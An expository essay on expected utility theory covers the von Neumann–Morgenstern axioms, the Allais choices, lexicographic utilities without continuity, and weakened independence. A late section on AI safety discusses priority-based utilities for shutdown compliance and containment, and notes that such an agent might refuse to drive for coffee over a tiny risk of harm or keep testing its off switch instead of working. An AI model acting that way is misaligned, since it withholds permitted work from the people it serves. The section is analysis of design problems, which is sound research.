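# Expected Utility Theory Without the Continuity or Independence Axiom

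## The four axioms and the theorem they yield

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk, where the possible results of each option have known probabilities. According to the theory, a rational agent gives each possible result a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use the theory to predict and judge choices.

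Expected utility is older than its modern foundation. Early probability theorists valued a gamble by its average payoff in money. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the subjective value of wealth instead, which grows more and more slowly as wealth rises. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, illustrates the problem with the earlier rule using a one-time wager with equal chances of gaining $21,000 or losing $20,000. Its average payoff is $500, yet a prudent person may well refuse it.

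In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of averaging, which Bernoulli had taken as his starting point, from a few conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences. The usual modern statement has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity concern the ordering of options of any kind, while continuity and independence concern how preferences respond to probabilities. An agent can violate either continuity or independence and still rank every option without contradiction. What such an agent's choices look like, and whether they are irrational, has been disputed since the 1950s.

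### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome describes how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30% chance of a holiday and a 70% chance of staying at home. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery, with probability 1.

Lotteries can themselves be prizes. If A and C are lotteries and p is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Only the final probabilities matter, so a one-in-two chance of a ticket that wins a car one time in five, and otherwise nothing, is the same lottery as a one-in-ten chance of the car. The framework does not cover an agent who cares about the number of stages for its own sake, unless the outcomes include the number of stages.

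A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that the agent is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B.

### The axioms

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

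Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. It is questionable whether a reasonable agent must have a view on how two more people learning to read compares with two more people reaching the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Together, the two axioms imply that the agent can rank all lotteries from worst to best, with ties allowed. Theories that drop continuity or independence usually keep both.

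Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability ceases to matter. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but who will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the sake of the second bar. No mixture of "two bars" and "death" is exactly as good as one bar for this person, so continuity fails. (Such preferences fit a lexicographic utility, a list of utilities in order of priority where a later entry counts only if all earlier ones are equal.)

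Independence means that a part two lotteries share does not affect the choice between them. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains the usual defence with a coin. Suppose the agent gets C if the coin lands tails and either A or B if it lands heads, and must choose between A and B before the flip. The choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, the agent in effect faces a plain choice between A and B. So the agent should choose as they would without the coin.

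The fourth axiom needs its "if and only if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the direction from A ≽ B to the mixtures, which is too weak. Suppose the only outcomes are winning and losing, and an agent prefers a certain win to everything else but is indifferent between all lotteries with any chance of losing. Mixing never reverses this agent's preferences, so the one-way axiom holds, as do the other three. Yet the agent is indifferent between a 99% and a 1% chance of winning, which is impossible for an expected utility maximiser who wants to win. The two-way axiom excludes this agent, because they prefer a sure win to a sure loss but become indifferent when each is mixed half and half with a loss.

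### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes x₁, …, xₙ. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is then this: an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent ranks every lottery by

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where pᵢ is the lottery's probability of xᵢ. A rule of this form is linear in probabilities: each outcome has a fixed value, and the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted sum.

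The function u is unique up to a positive linear transformation. If u works, then so does au + b for any number b and any positive number a, and no other function does. As with temperature scales, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences are fixed. If only the ranking of outcomes were fixed, the numbers could be stretched in any way that kept their order, and their averages would mean nothing. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

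Three outcomes are enough to show how the proof works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays, with Cardiff the best, Amsterdam the worst, and Bangkok in between. Set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. Let G(q) be the gamble that gives Cardiff with probability q and Amsterdam otherwise.

Because Bangkok lies strictly between the other two, Continuity implies that there is some q for which the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and G(q). If q is 3/4, we define u(Bangkok) = 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, Bangkok would get a 4, which is also three quarters of the way up.

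Independence implies that there can be only one such q. If q is larger than r, G(q) and G(r) differ only on a slice of probability of size q − r, where G(q) gives Cardiff and G(r) gives Amsterdam. The agent prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, so by independence the agent prefers G(q) to G(r).

Independence also makes the rule linear. Take any lottery L with probabilities c for Cardiff, b for Bangkok and a for Amsterdam. The agent is indifferent between Bangkok and G(3/4), so by independence one can put G(3/4) in Bangkok's place inside L without making L better or worse. Now only Cardiff and Amsterdam remain, and the total probability of Cardiff is c + ¾b. Hence

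L ∼ G(c + ¾b), and c + ¾b = c·u(Cardiff) + b·u(Bangkok) + a·u(Amsterdam).

Every lottery is as good as some gamble G between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of Cardiff, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. For example, a lottery with a 20% chance of Cardiff, 40% of Bangkok and 40% of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it is as good as a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If there are more outcomes, we repeat the step for each one between the best and the worst.

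Without continuity, there may be no number to assign to Bangkok. Even if the number exists, we need independence to justify the substitution, because otherwise the value of Bangkok inside a lottery may depend on what else the lottery contains.

The utility derived in this proof differs slightly from Bernoulli's. Fishburn illustrates the difference by asking which sum lies midway between $0 and $100. For Bernoulli, it is the sum x for which the agent prefers $100 to x exactly as strongly as it prefers x to $0. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the sum that the agent finds exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The two sums can differ. In the modern theory, utility summarises choices between lotteries, so careful writers claim only that the agent acts as if it maximised an average.

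### The probability triangle

A single diagram, which goes back to the economist Jacob Marschak in 1950, can show all lotteries over three given outcomes. Let p₁ be the probability of the worst outcome and p₃ that of the best. The middle outcome then has probability 1 − p₁ − p₃, so p₁ and p₃ fix the lottery. With p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₃ on the vertical, the lotteries fill a right-angled triangle. Its corners represent getting one outcome for certain, with the middle outcome at the origin, the worst at the right and the best at the top. Moving up shifts probability from the middle outcome to the best, and moving left shifts it from the worst to the middle, so preference increases towards the upper left.

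An indifference line connects lotteries that the agent finds equally good. For an expected utility maximiser with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, all lotteries of value k satisfy

p₁u₁ + (1 − p₁ − p₃)u₂ + p₃u₃ = k.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂). The slope does not depend on k, so all the lines are parallel. As Machina points out, the slope of a single line is then enough to determine the agent's preferences over the whole triangle. A more risk-averse agent has steeper lines, because it demands a larger increase in the probability of the best outcome for each increase in the probability of the worst.

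The geometry also shows what independence requires. Mixing A and B with the same C shrinks the segment from A to B towards C without changing its direction. If A and B lie on one indifference line, independence implies that the shrunken segment also lies along an indifference line, wherever C is. Indifference lines that curved or fanned out would violate independence.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that has been central to the debate over independence ever since. In the version most authors use, the agent chooses first between gambles A and B, and then between C and D. A is $1 million for certain. B is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C is an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing. D is a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

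Many people choose A and D. One can see what is odd about this by dividing the probability into three blocks.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

In the first two columns A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. The last column differs between the two choices, but within each choice it is the same for both options.

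Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and prefers A to B. Writing u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, this means

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(1) from both sides:

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Suppose the same agent prefers D to C:

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides:

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

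The two results contradict each other. No utilities fit both choices, however much the agent dislikes risk or values the first million.

The same conclusion follows from independence without any mention of utility. Let R be the gamble that gives $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Then:

- A = 0.11($1 million) + 0.89($1 million)
- B = 0.11R + 0.89($1 million)
- C = 0.11($1 million) + 0.89(nothing)
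- D = 0.11R + 0.89(nothing)

By independence, the agent prefers A to B if and only if they prefer a sure $1 million to R, and they prefer C to D under the same condition. So an agent who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, and vice versa.

The four gambles form a parallelogram in the triangle. Moving from A to B adds 0.01 to the chance of nothing and 0.10 to the chance of $5 million, and so does moving from C to D, so both segments have a slope of 10. An agent with parallel indifference lines chooses A and C if the lines are steeper than 10, and B and D if they are flatter. To choose A and D, an agent needs lines that are steeper near A and B than near C and D.

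### Stronger and weaker versions

"Independence" and "continuity" each name a family of axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left independence implicit, and Marschak, John Nash and Edmond Malinvaud first stated it explicitly between 1950 and 1952. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, compares the many versions that have appeared since and asks which pairs still yield the theorem.

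The two classic pairs of axioms show a trade-off between independence and continuity. The usual form of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem combines full independence with a modest "Archimedean" continuity. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor assumed much less independence. They required only that if A ∼ B, then an even-chance mixture of A with C is as good as an even-chance mixture of B with C. But they assumed a stronger form of continuity. If every mixture of A and C in a sequence is at least as good as B and the weights approach a limit, then the mixture at the limit must also be at least as good as B, and the same must hold for "at most as good". Fishburn remarks that the stronger continuity compensates for the weaker independence.

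Ozbek goes further by breaking independence into weaker conditions. Under translation independence, the agent's preference between two mixtures stays the same when the part they share changes, as long as the weights do not. Choosing A and D violates this condition, because the preference reverses when the shared part changes from $1 million to nothing, even though the weight on the parts that differ stays at 0.11. Under scale independence, a preference stays the same when both lotteries are mixed with the worst outcome in the same proportion. Under Ozbek's strict form of betweenness, a mixture of two lotteries ranks strictly between them if one is better than the other, and is as good as both if they are equally good.

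Even without continuity, translation independence combined with either scale independence or betweenness is equivalent to full independence. Scale independence and betweenness together are not. Ozbek's counterexample is an agent who first compares lotteries by the chance of the best outcome given that the worst does not happen, and breaks ties by the chance of avoiding the worst. Suppose lottery P gives the best and middle outcomes a 40% chance each, lottery Q gives them 20% each, and the worst outcome takes the remainder. The agent prefers P, because the first criterion is one half for both lotteries and P is more likely to avoid the worst outcome. When each lottery is mixed in equal parts with the best outcome, the first criterion becomes 7/9 for P's mixture and 6/7 for Q's, so the preference reverses.

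A very mild form of continuity, "weak continuity", removes such cases. It requires that any two outcomes above the worst can be traded against each other at some rate. That is, there must be two equally good lotteries, one with a higher chance of the first outcome and a lower chance of the second, that otherwise differ only in the chance of the worst outcome. Ozbek proves that weak continuity, scale independence and betweenness together yield expected utility in full.

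Translation independence and weak continuity alone do not yield the theorem. Ozbek constructs a counterexample in which an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility but breaks ties by an arithmetical property of the probabilities, such as whether their difference is rational. Translation independence is sufficient when combined with a strong continuity axiom, under which no preference between two mixtures may jump as their common weight approaches a limit. This holds even if translation independence is assumed only for even-chance mixtures.

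| Form of independence | Form of continuity | Expected utility follows? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Archimedean | Yes |
| Even-chance mixtures, indifference only | Herstein–Milnor | Yes |
| Scale independence and betweenness | None | No |
| Scale independence and betweenness | Weak | Yes |
| Translation independence | Weak | No |
| Translation independence, even-chance mixtures only | Strong | Yes |

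So one cannot judge a violation of independence without considering which continuity axiom is paired with it. Someone who chooses A and D violates translation independence. If their preferences satisfy weak continuity, they must also violate scale independence or betweenness, because weak continuity and those two axioms together imply translation independence. Without any continuity axiom, preferences must satisfy a stronger independence axiom to keep even the parallel structure of the triangle.

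### A theorem and a demand

Nobody disputes the theorem that an agent's preferences can be represented by an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy the axioms. The claim that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms is separate and needs its own argument.

Some philosophers have treated the theorem as if it were that argument. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that theorems of this kind can justify the rule of maximising expected utility. One reason for caution is that an agent who satisfies the axioms can also be described as maximising the cube of expected utility, since cubing leaves every comparison unchanged. The theorem guarantees that the agent's preferences can be described in terms of averages, but it gives no reason to think that the agent does, or ought to, take averages.

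The theory has to be defended axiom by axiom, and Gustafsson attempts this with money pumps. A money pump is a series of choices, known to the agent, in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson finds money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only a near money pump against those who violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

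Continuity has the weakest support of the four axioms. Independence has the argument from the coin, whether or not that argument succeeds. Fishburn calls continuity "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than to any intuitive idea of rationality. He does grant it some common sense, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a large enough chance of A, with C otherwise, should be better than B.

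## Preferences without continuity

Most of expected utility theory holds without continuity, as Melvin Hausner showed in the early 1950s, first in a RAND Corporation report and then in a 1954 chapter. An agent whose preferences satisfy the other three axioms still compares lotteries by probability-weighted averages of utility, but representing those preferences may require several utility functions in a fixed order of priority.

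### Hausner's theorem

With finitely many outcomes, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by a list of utility functions U₁, U₂, …, U_d, applied in order. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected value under U₁. If the two lotteries tie, the agent compares them under U₂, then U₃, and so on, and is indifferent if they tie under every function. This representation is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way. The expected value under each function is linear in probabilities, and a list with one function is ordinary expected utility.

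Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, gives the example of someone who ranks money gambles by their average payoff and breaks ties in favour of the smaller variance. This person prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but prefers an even chance of $100.02 or nothing to the sure $50, because its average is one cent higher. Variance is not linear in probabilities, but the list U₁(x) = x, U₂(x) = −x² still gives the right ranking. This is because the variance of x is the average of x² minus the square of the average of x, and the second term is the same for gambles that tie on the average.

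Continuity fails for this person. They prefer a sure $51 to a sure $50, and a sure $50 to the even chance of $100 or nothing. Any mixture of the sure $51 and the even chance has an average payoff above $50, so they prefer it to the sure $50, however small the chance of getting the $51.

The probability triangle shows why the theorem holds. By independence, whether a move from one lottery to another is an improvement depends only on its direction, not on its starting point or length. The reverse of an improvement is a worsening, and two improvements in a row make an improvement. So, unless the agent is indifferent to everything, the improving directions fill exactly one side of some straight line. U₁ measures how far a lottery lies towards that side. If the agent is indifferent to movement along the line itself, the result is the parallel indifference lines of expected utility theory. Otherwise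 the agent prefers one way along the line to the other, and U₂ measures how far a lottery lies that way. With n outcomes, the same argument runs in n − 1 dimensions and each utility accounts for one of them, so at most n − 1 utilities are needed.

An ordinary utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit. A priority list leaves more freedom, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains. One can shift each entry, multiply it by a positive number, and add any multiple of an earlier entry to it. In Nakamura's example, 100x − x² works as well as −x² for the second entry, because the extra term has the same expected value for both gambles whenever the second entry matters. So one cannot tell from the second entry how much the agent cares about the second priority across outcomes that differ on the first.

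### Lists without an end, or without a beginning

Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem with a finite list and no restriction on the outcomes, which is too strong. Nakamura points out that Hausner's axioms in general yield an infinite list, and Hausner noted that the list is finite if the space of lotteries has finitely many dimensions.

Preferences without continuity can go wrong when there is an endless series of prizes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, each incomparably more important than the one before, and x₀ is no prize at all. An agent might compare two lotteries by finding the greatest prize to which they give different probabilities, and pick the lottery that makes this prize more likely. As long as each lottery has only finitely many possible prizes, this rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. But it also implies that any chance of x₂, however small, is better than x₁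 for certain, any chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on.

Suppose that a finite list of d utilities represented this agent, with every utility of x₀ set to zero. Each other prize has a first place on the list where its utility is not zero. That place must come earlier for x₂ than for x₁. If it came later, the agent would prefer x₁ to x₂, and if it were the same, a small enough chance of x₂ would have a lower expected value there than x₁ for certain. By the same reasoning, x₃ needs a still earlier place, and so on for each further prize, so the list has room for at most d prizes besides x₀.

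An infinite list with a first entry doesn't work either, because one can take only finitely many steps towards the front. This agent needs a list with no first entry. Any two lotteries can still be compared, because they differ on only finitely many prizes and one of those is the greatest.

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, give a general treatment of such cases that replaces the list with a single value from a number system containing the real numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Let ε be positive but smaller than every positive real number. Each value is a sum of powers of ε with real coefficients, such as 3 + 2ε. The greater of two values is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest exponent where their coefficients differ. For example, 3 + 2ε is greater than 3 + ε but less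 than 3.001. The prizes above can have the utilities ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³ and so on, each infinitely greater than the last.

Pedersen and Alexander prove, without assuming continuity or bounded payoffs, that expected values of this kind can represent any complete and coherent preference ranking over a suitable space of gambles. Their coherence requirement adapts one that the statistician Bruno de Finetti used for probability, under which no combination of exchanges the agent accepts may add up to a loss. If the ranking requires no infinitely large or small values, the number system reduces to the real numbers and the result is ordinary expected utility theory.

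Peter Fishburn gave a simpler derivation of Hausner's theorem in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), and traced the levels of the list to classes of preference intervals, where an interval contains everything that ranks between two given lotteries. Nakamura later found a condition on preferences alone that, given the other axioms, holds exactly when a list of n entries is enough. For n = 2, the condition rules out two successive leaps in importance among any four lotteries ranked A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D: if every positive chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than B, then some positive chance of B, with D otherwise, must be worse than C.

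### One infinitely bad outcome

In the simplest case of practical interest, the agent wants to avoid a single outcome D, such as death or the destruction of a city, above all else. Every other outcome is called safe, and a lottery is safe if it has no chance of D. Shakerinava and colleagues capture this attitude with an axiom called Safety First: any lottery with a positive chance of D, however small, is worse than every safe lottery. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, as well as continuity among safe lotteries.

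Continuity then fails once D is included. Suppose A and B are safe lotteries with A ≻ B, so that A ≻ B ≻ D. No mixture pA + (1−p)D is exactly as good as B. If p is less than 1, the mixture has some chance of D, so by Safety First it is worse than B. If p equals 1, the mixture is A, which is better than B.

Safety First mentions only the comparison between safe and unsafe lotteries. With independence, it also settles every choice between two unsafe ones. Suppose K gives D with probability r, and L gives D with a higher probability s. Both contain at least a probability r of D, so we can write

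K = rD + (1−r)K′ and L = rD + (1−r)L′,

where K′ is safe, and L′ still gives D with probability (s−r)/(1−r). By independence, the shared part does not matter, and the agent prefers K to L if and only if they prefer K′ to L′. They do, because K′ is safe and L′ is not. So the lottery with the lower risk of D always wins. If the risks are equal, L′ is safe too, and the agent's ordinary preferences among safe lotteries decide.

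Two utility functions are therefore enough. The first is −1 for D and 0 for every other outcome, so its expected value is minus the probability of D. The second is an ordinary utility function for the safe outcomes, with 0 for D.

This preference is more extreme than what most people mean when they say that safety comes first. Suppose one medical treatment carries a one-in-a-million risk of D and does nothing else for the patient, while another carries a risk of one in 999,999 and also cures every illness the patient has. The agent takes the first. In the probability triangle, with D in the right-hand corner, the agent wants to move left, however small the move, and cares about moving up only if they cannot move left.

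No numerical score for lotteries can represent this ranking, even if the score need not be an average. Suppose such a score existed. For every risk r below 1, there is a better and a worse lottery with that risk, and their scores would be the endpoints of an interval. The intervals for different risks could not overlap, because every lottery at a lower risk beats every lottery at a higher one. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction. But there are more possible risks than fractions, because the fractions can be listed in a sequence and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

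*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* covers a broader class of cases, in which continuity holds within one set of options but fails for options outside it. If the preferences are complete, the representation follows directly from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

### A large but finite penalty

An ordinary expected utility maximiser can also care a great deal about avoiding D. Let r be a lottery's probability of D, and let v be the contribution of its safe outcomes to expected utility. This agent ranks lotteries by

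v − Mr,

where M is the penalty for D. They accept an additional risk d in return for a gain g whenever g is greater than Md. A larger M makes them more cautious, but for any M there is a risk small enough to be worth taking. If M is a billion, a gain of 1 justifies any added risk below one in a billion. In the triangle, a larger penalty makes the indifference lines steeper, and no finite penalty makes them vertical.

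So no M reproduces the priority ranking over all lotteries, but a large enough M does over any finite set of options. Let G be the largest difference in v between any two options, and let d be the smallest difference in risk between any two options whose risks differ. If M is greater than G/d, the safer of two options always scores higher, because its lower risk is worth at least Md, which exceeds G, the most it can lose in v. If two options have the same risk, their penalties cancel and v determines their ranking.

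Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Option | Risk of D | v | Score if M = 40 million | Score if M = 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in a million | 10 | −390 | −490 |
| 2 | 20 in a million | 500 | −300 | −500 |
| 3 | 20 in a million | 400 | −400 | −600 |

The priority ranking is 1, 2, 3. The largest difference in v is 490 and the smallest difference in risk is 10 in a million, so any M above 49 million gives the same order. With M at 40 million, option 2 comes first. If we add a fourth option with a risk of 11 in a million and a v of 500, it scores −50 with M at 50 million and beats the others, but the agent with priorities still chooses option 1. We have to raise M above 490 million to restore the agreement.

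No finite record of choices can prove that someone violates continuity by treating an outcome as infinitely bad, because a very large finite penalty can always explain the same choices. An agent with a finite penalty is guaranteed to choose differently from one with an infinite penalty only if somebody can keep offering them smaller and smaller risks of the outcome for the same gain.

A limit on risk is another way to put safety first. Shakerinava and colleagues compare it with strict priorities and penalties, using an agent that has to reach a target by a short path, where part of the ground is unsafe. With strict priorities, the agent takes the shortest path that avoids the unsafe ground. In the paper's drawing, the agent with a penalty cuts through part of the unsafe ground to save distance. An agent that minimises distance subject to a maximum permitted risk does either, depending on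 the maximum. A maximum of zero gives the same path as strict priorities, but only if a path without risk exists. If every path crosses some unsafe ground, the zero limit rules out all of them, while the agent with strict priorities still takes the least dangerous one.

### The possibility rule

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong has argued that dropping continuity allows worse preferences than priorities. He describes an agent who wants only to have had, at some point, a chance of becoming heavyweight champion of the world. This agent prefers any lottery with a positive probability of the title to any lottery without one, but does not care how large the probability is, so a 99% chance is no better than one in a trillion. Armstrong first presented this rule as compatible with all the other axioms, in which case continuity would be the axiom that rules it out.

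Whether that is right depends on which independence axiom one uses. Let f(L) be 1 if lottery L gives some chance of the title and 0 otherwise. A mixture of A and C gives a chance of the title if either of them does, so its value of f is the larger of f(A) and f(C). If f(A) is at least f(B), then the larger of f(A) and f(C) is at least the larger of f(B) and f(C). Mixing therefore never reverses a preference, and the agent satisfies the one-way version of independence.

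They fail the two-way version that expected utility theory requires. Suppose A and C each give some chance of the title and B gives none. The agent prefers A to B. But the agent is indifferent between a half-and-half mixture of A with C and one of B with C, because both contain C and so give some chance of the title.

The rule satisfies the continuity axiom in its usual form. That axiom applies to three lotteries with A ≻ B ≻ C, and an agent who sorts all lotteries into two classes never has three such lotteries. The rule violates only stronger forms of continuity, such as Herstein and Milnor's. A mixture with a one-in-n chance of the title is as good as the title for every n, but the limit of these mixtures, which has no chance of the title, is worse.

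Armstrong's agent is thus a mirror image of the one who cares only about whether a win is certain, and independence rules out both. Hausner's theorem applies to someone who drops continuity but keeps two-way independence. If they value the title infinitely more than everything else, they want the highest probability of it they can get.

### Does reason require continuity?

The usual counterexample to continuity compares gaining a penny, keeping what you have now, and dying. Continuity implies that you should accept some sufficiently small probability of death for the penny. Many people reject this without feeling confused.

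A common reply is that these people take such risks every day. They cross a busy road to get a bargain, or drive without a seat belt because putting it on is a nuisance. *Value and unacceptable risk* (2005) answers that it may well be reasonable to take a very small risk of a great loss for a small improvement, but that continuity, as a requirement of rationality, implies that refusing is unreasonable. The fact that most of us accept such risks does not show that.

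The everyday cases have more force against people who would risk death for things that matter but not for pennies. Suppose you would accept a risk of death of up to one in a thousand for some great prize, and a penny is worth as much to you as a one-in-a-billion chance of that prize. If your present situation has utility 0 and the prize has utility 1, then the penny has utility one billionth and death has utility −999, so you should accept a risk of death of about one in a trillion for the penny. To avoid this conclusion while keeping the other axioms, you have to either refuse every risk of death for the great prize as well, or hold that any chance of the prize, however small, is worth more than a penny.

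This calculation relies on independence, but *Continuity and catastrophic risk* derives a similar conflict without it. Given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, even continuity restricted to easy cases conflicts with refusing to risk catastrophe for small gains. So one cannot preserve the intuition about the penny just by limiting continuity to the cases where it looks harmless. The paper also explores a still weaker form of continuity that avoids the conflict. I find it more natural to conclude that the intuition is about risks too small to think about than that death is infinitely worse than losing a penny, but the argument does not establish this.

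Another objection is that the lower priorities would almost never matter. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay sympathetic to dropping continuity, considers someone who prefers green socks to red ones but would not give up any probability of immortality to get them. On a priority list, the colour of the socks counts only if both choices lead to exactly the same chance of immortality. This is rare because almost every action slightly affects one's health or safety. Someone who took the list seriously would keep thinking about which pair is better for their chances instead of choosing the green socks. The essay's most plausible exception is an online auction that is about to close, where the bidder has run out of time to find a difference.

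The essay concludes that little is lost by using ordinary expected utility for the top priority alone. This can also be a reason not to have strict priorities. People do care about socks, and an agent with strict priorities can hardly act on that, unlike one that gives death a large finite penalty.

Treating very small differences in risk as ties would fix this but violate transitivity. Suppose an agent ignores differences in risk below one in a million. Option A has no risk and a value of 1, option B has a risk of 0.6 in a million and a value of 2, and option C has a risk of 1.2 in a million and a value of 3. The agent prefers C to B and B to A, because both differences in risk are too small to count. But the difference between A and C is large enough to count, so the agent prefers A to C.

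*On the Foundations of Game Theory* shows that the standard results for finite zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, can also fail without continuity. With ordinary utilities, players in these games always have a stable pair of strategies if they may choose at random. For example, suppose one player hides in a warm or a cold room and the other searches one of the two. The searcher wants above all to find the hider but, if the chances are equal, would rather search the warm room. The hider wants the opposite. If the hider favours either room, the searcher goes there, and the hider would do better to switch to the other. If the hider picks each room half the time, the searcher always goes to the warm room, and the hider would do better to always pick the cold one, so no pair of strategies is stable. If warmth had a small finite value instead, the hider could make the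 searcher indifferent between the rooms by choosing the warm one slightly less than half the time.

None of this shows that a single agent who violates continuity is irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to show this by arguing that such an agent can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars with a bite missing to one bar, and one bar to two bars with any risk of death. They would give up the bite to remove the risk from the two bars, however tiny it was. An expected utility maximiser would also give up something to remove a risk, but less and less as the risk shrank. A second version of the argument concerns people who value some prize infinitely and would give up a fixed amount for any chance of it, however small.

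These are not quite money pumps, because the candy lover gives up the bite to get rid of a real risk. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, that a rational agent does not give up a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability. He grants that this may be less plausible than the principle behind true money pumps, though he still finds it compelling. He also grants that an infinite difference in value may justify giving up that amount, and limits the argument to agents who have no rationally permissible differences of that kind. But the two sides' dispute is over whether such differences are permissible.

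Gustafsson also mentions a rule, "Stochastic Leximin", that violates continuity but that nobody can exploit for a sure loss. An agent who follows it looks for the worst outcome to which two lotteries give different probabilities, and prefers the lottery that makes that outcome less likely. The rule satisfies the other three axioms. It is a priority list in Hausner's sense, in which avoiding the worst outcome comes first, avoiding the second worst comes next, and so on. Since the agent's preferences are consistent and do not lead to a sure loss, the case against them has to rest on how extreme they are.

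### Safety requirements and shutdown instructions

Recent interest in preferences without continuity comes partly from research on AI safety. Shakerinava and colleagues want them for tasks where a critical safety requirement should come before everything else, such as keeping an AI system inside a restricted test environment. They would also use them for an agent that should reach a goal first and only then try to save time. They acknowledge that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody wants to trade off, and such objectives may be uncommon in practice. If the environment is known and fixed, a single utility may be enough, as one would expect from the argument about finite penalties.

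*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers how to design an AI agent that shuts down when told to, does not interfere with the instruction, and otherwise does its work well. It first considers adding a bonus for obeying the instruction to the value of the agent's tasks. For a fixed set of tasks, the bonus only has to exceed the largest possible difference in task value. But as the number of tasks grows, so does the total value at stake, and the bonus has to grow too. An infinite bonus does not help, because it gives every obedient option the same infinite value, however well the agent does its work. Representing utility as a list with two entries, compared by obedience first and total task value second, avoids both problems.

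The word "requires" in the title is accurate only if the value of the tasks has no upper limit. A designer who capped the total value could instead use a finite bonus above the cap, at least where the agent can simply choose whether to obey.

Uncertainty causes more trouble. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to drive a car to fetch a coffee, since every drive has some chance of killing someone. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear and its consequences are easier to plan for, just as a qualified pilot can take over when an aircraft's autopilot switches off. But their model treats obedience as something the agent either chooses or does not. If the agent can only make a successful shutdown more or less likely, the same problem arises. By its own priorities, the agent should then keep testing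 the off switch rather than do any work, as long as each test makes a successful shutdown even slightly more likely.

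## Preferences without independence

An agent who gives up independence can still assign a single number to every lottery, but that number need not be an average of fixed utilities. This allows many more decision rules than giving up continuity does. Without continuity, the agent still compares averages, though perhaps of several utilities, with each later one breaking ties left by those before it. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, put the number of alternatives to expected utility "well into double figures", and most of them relax independence.

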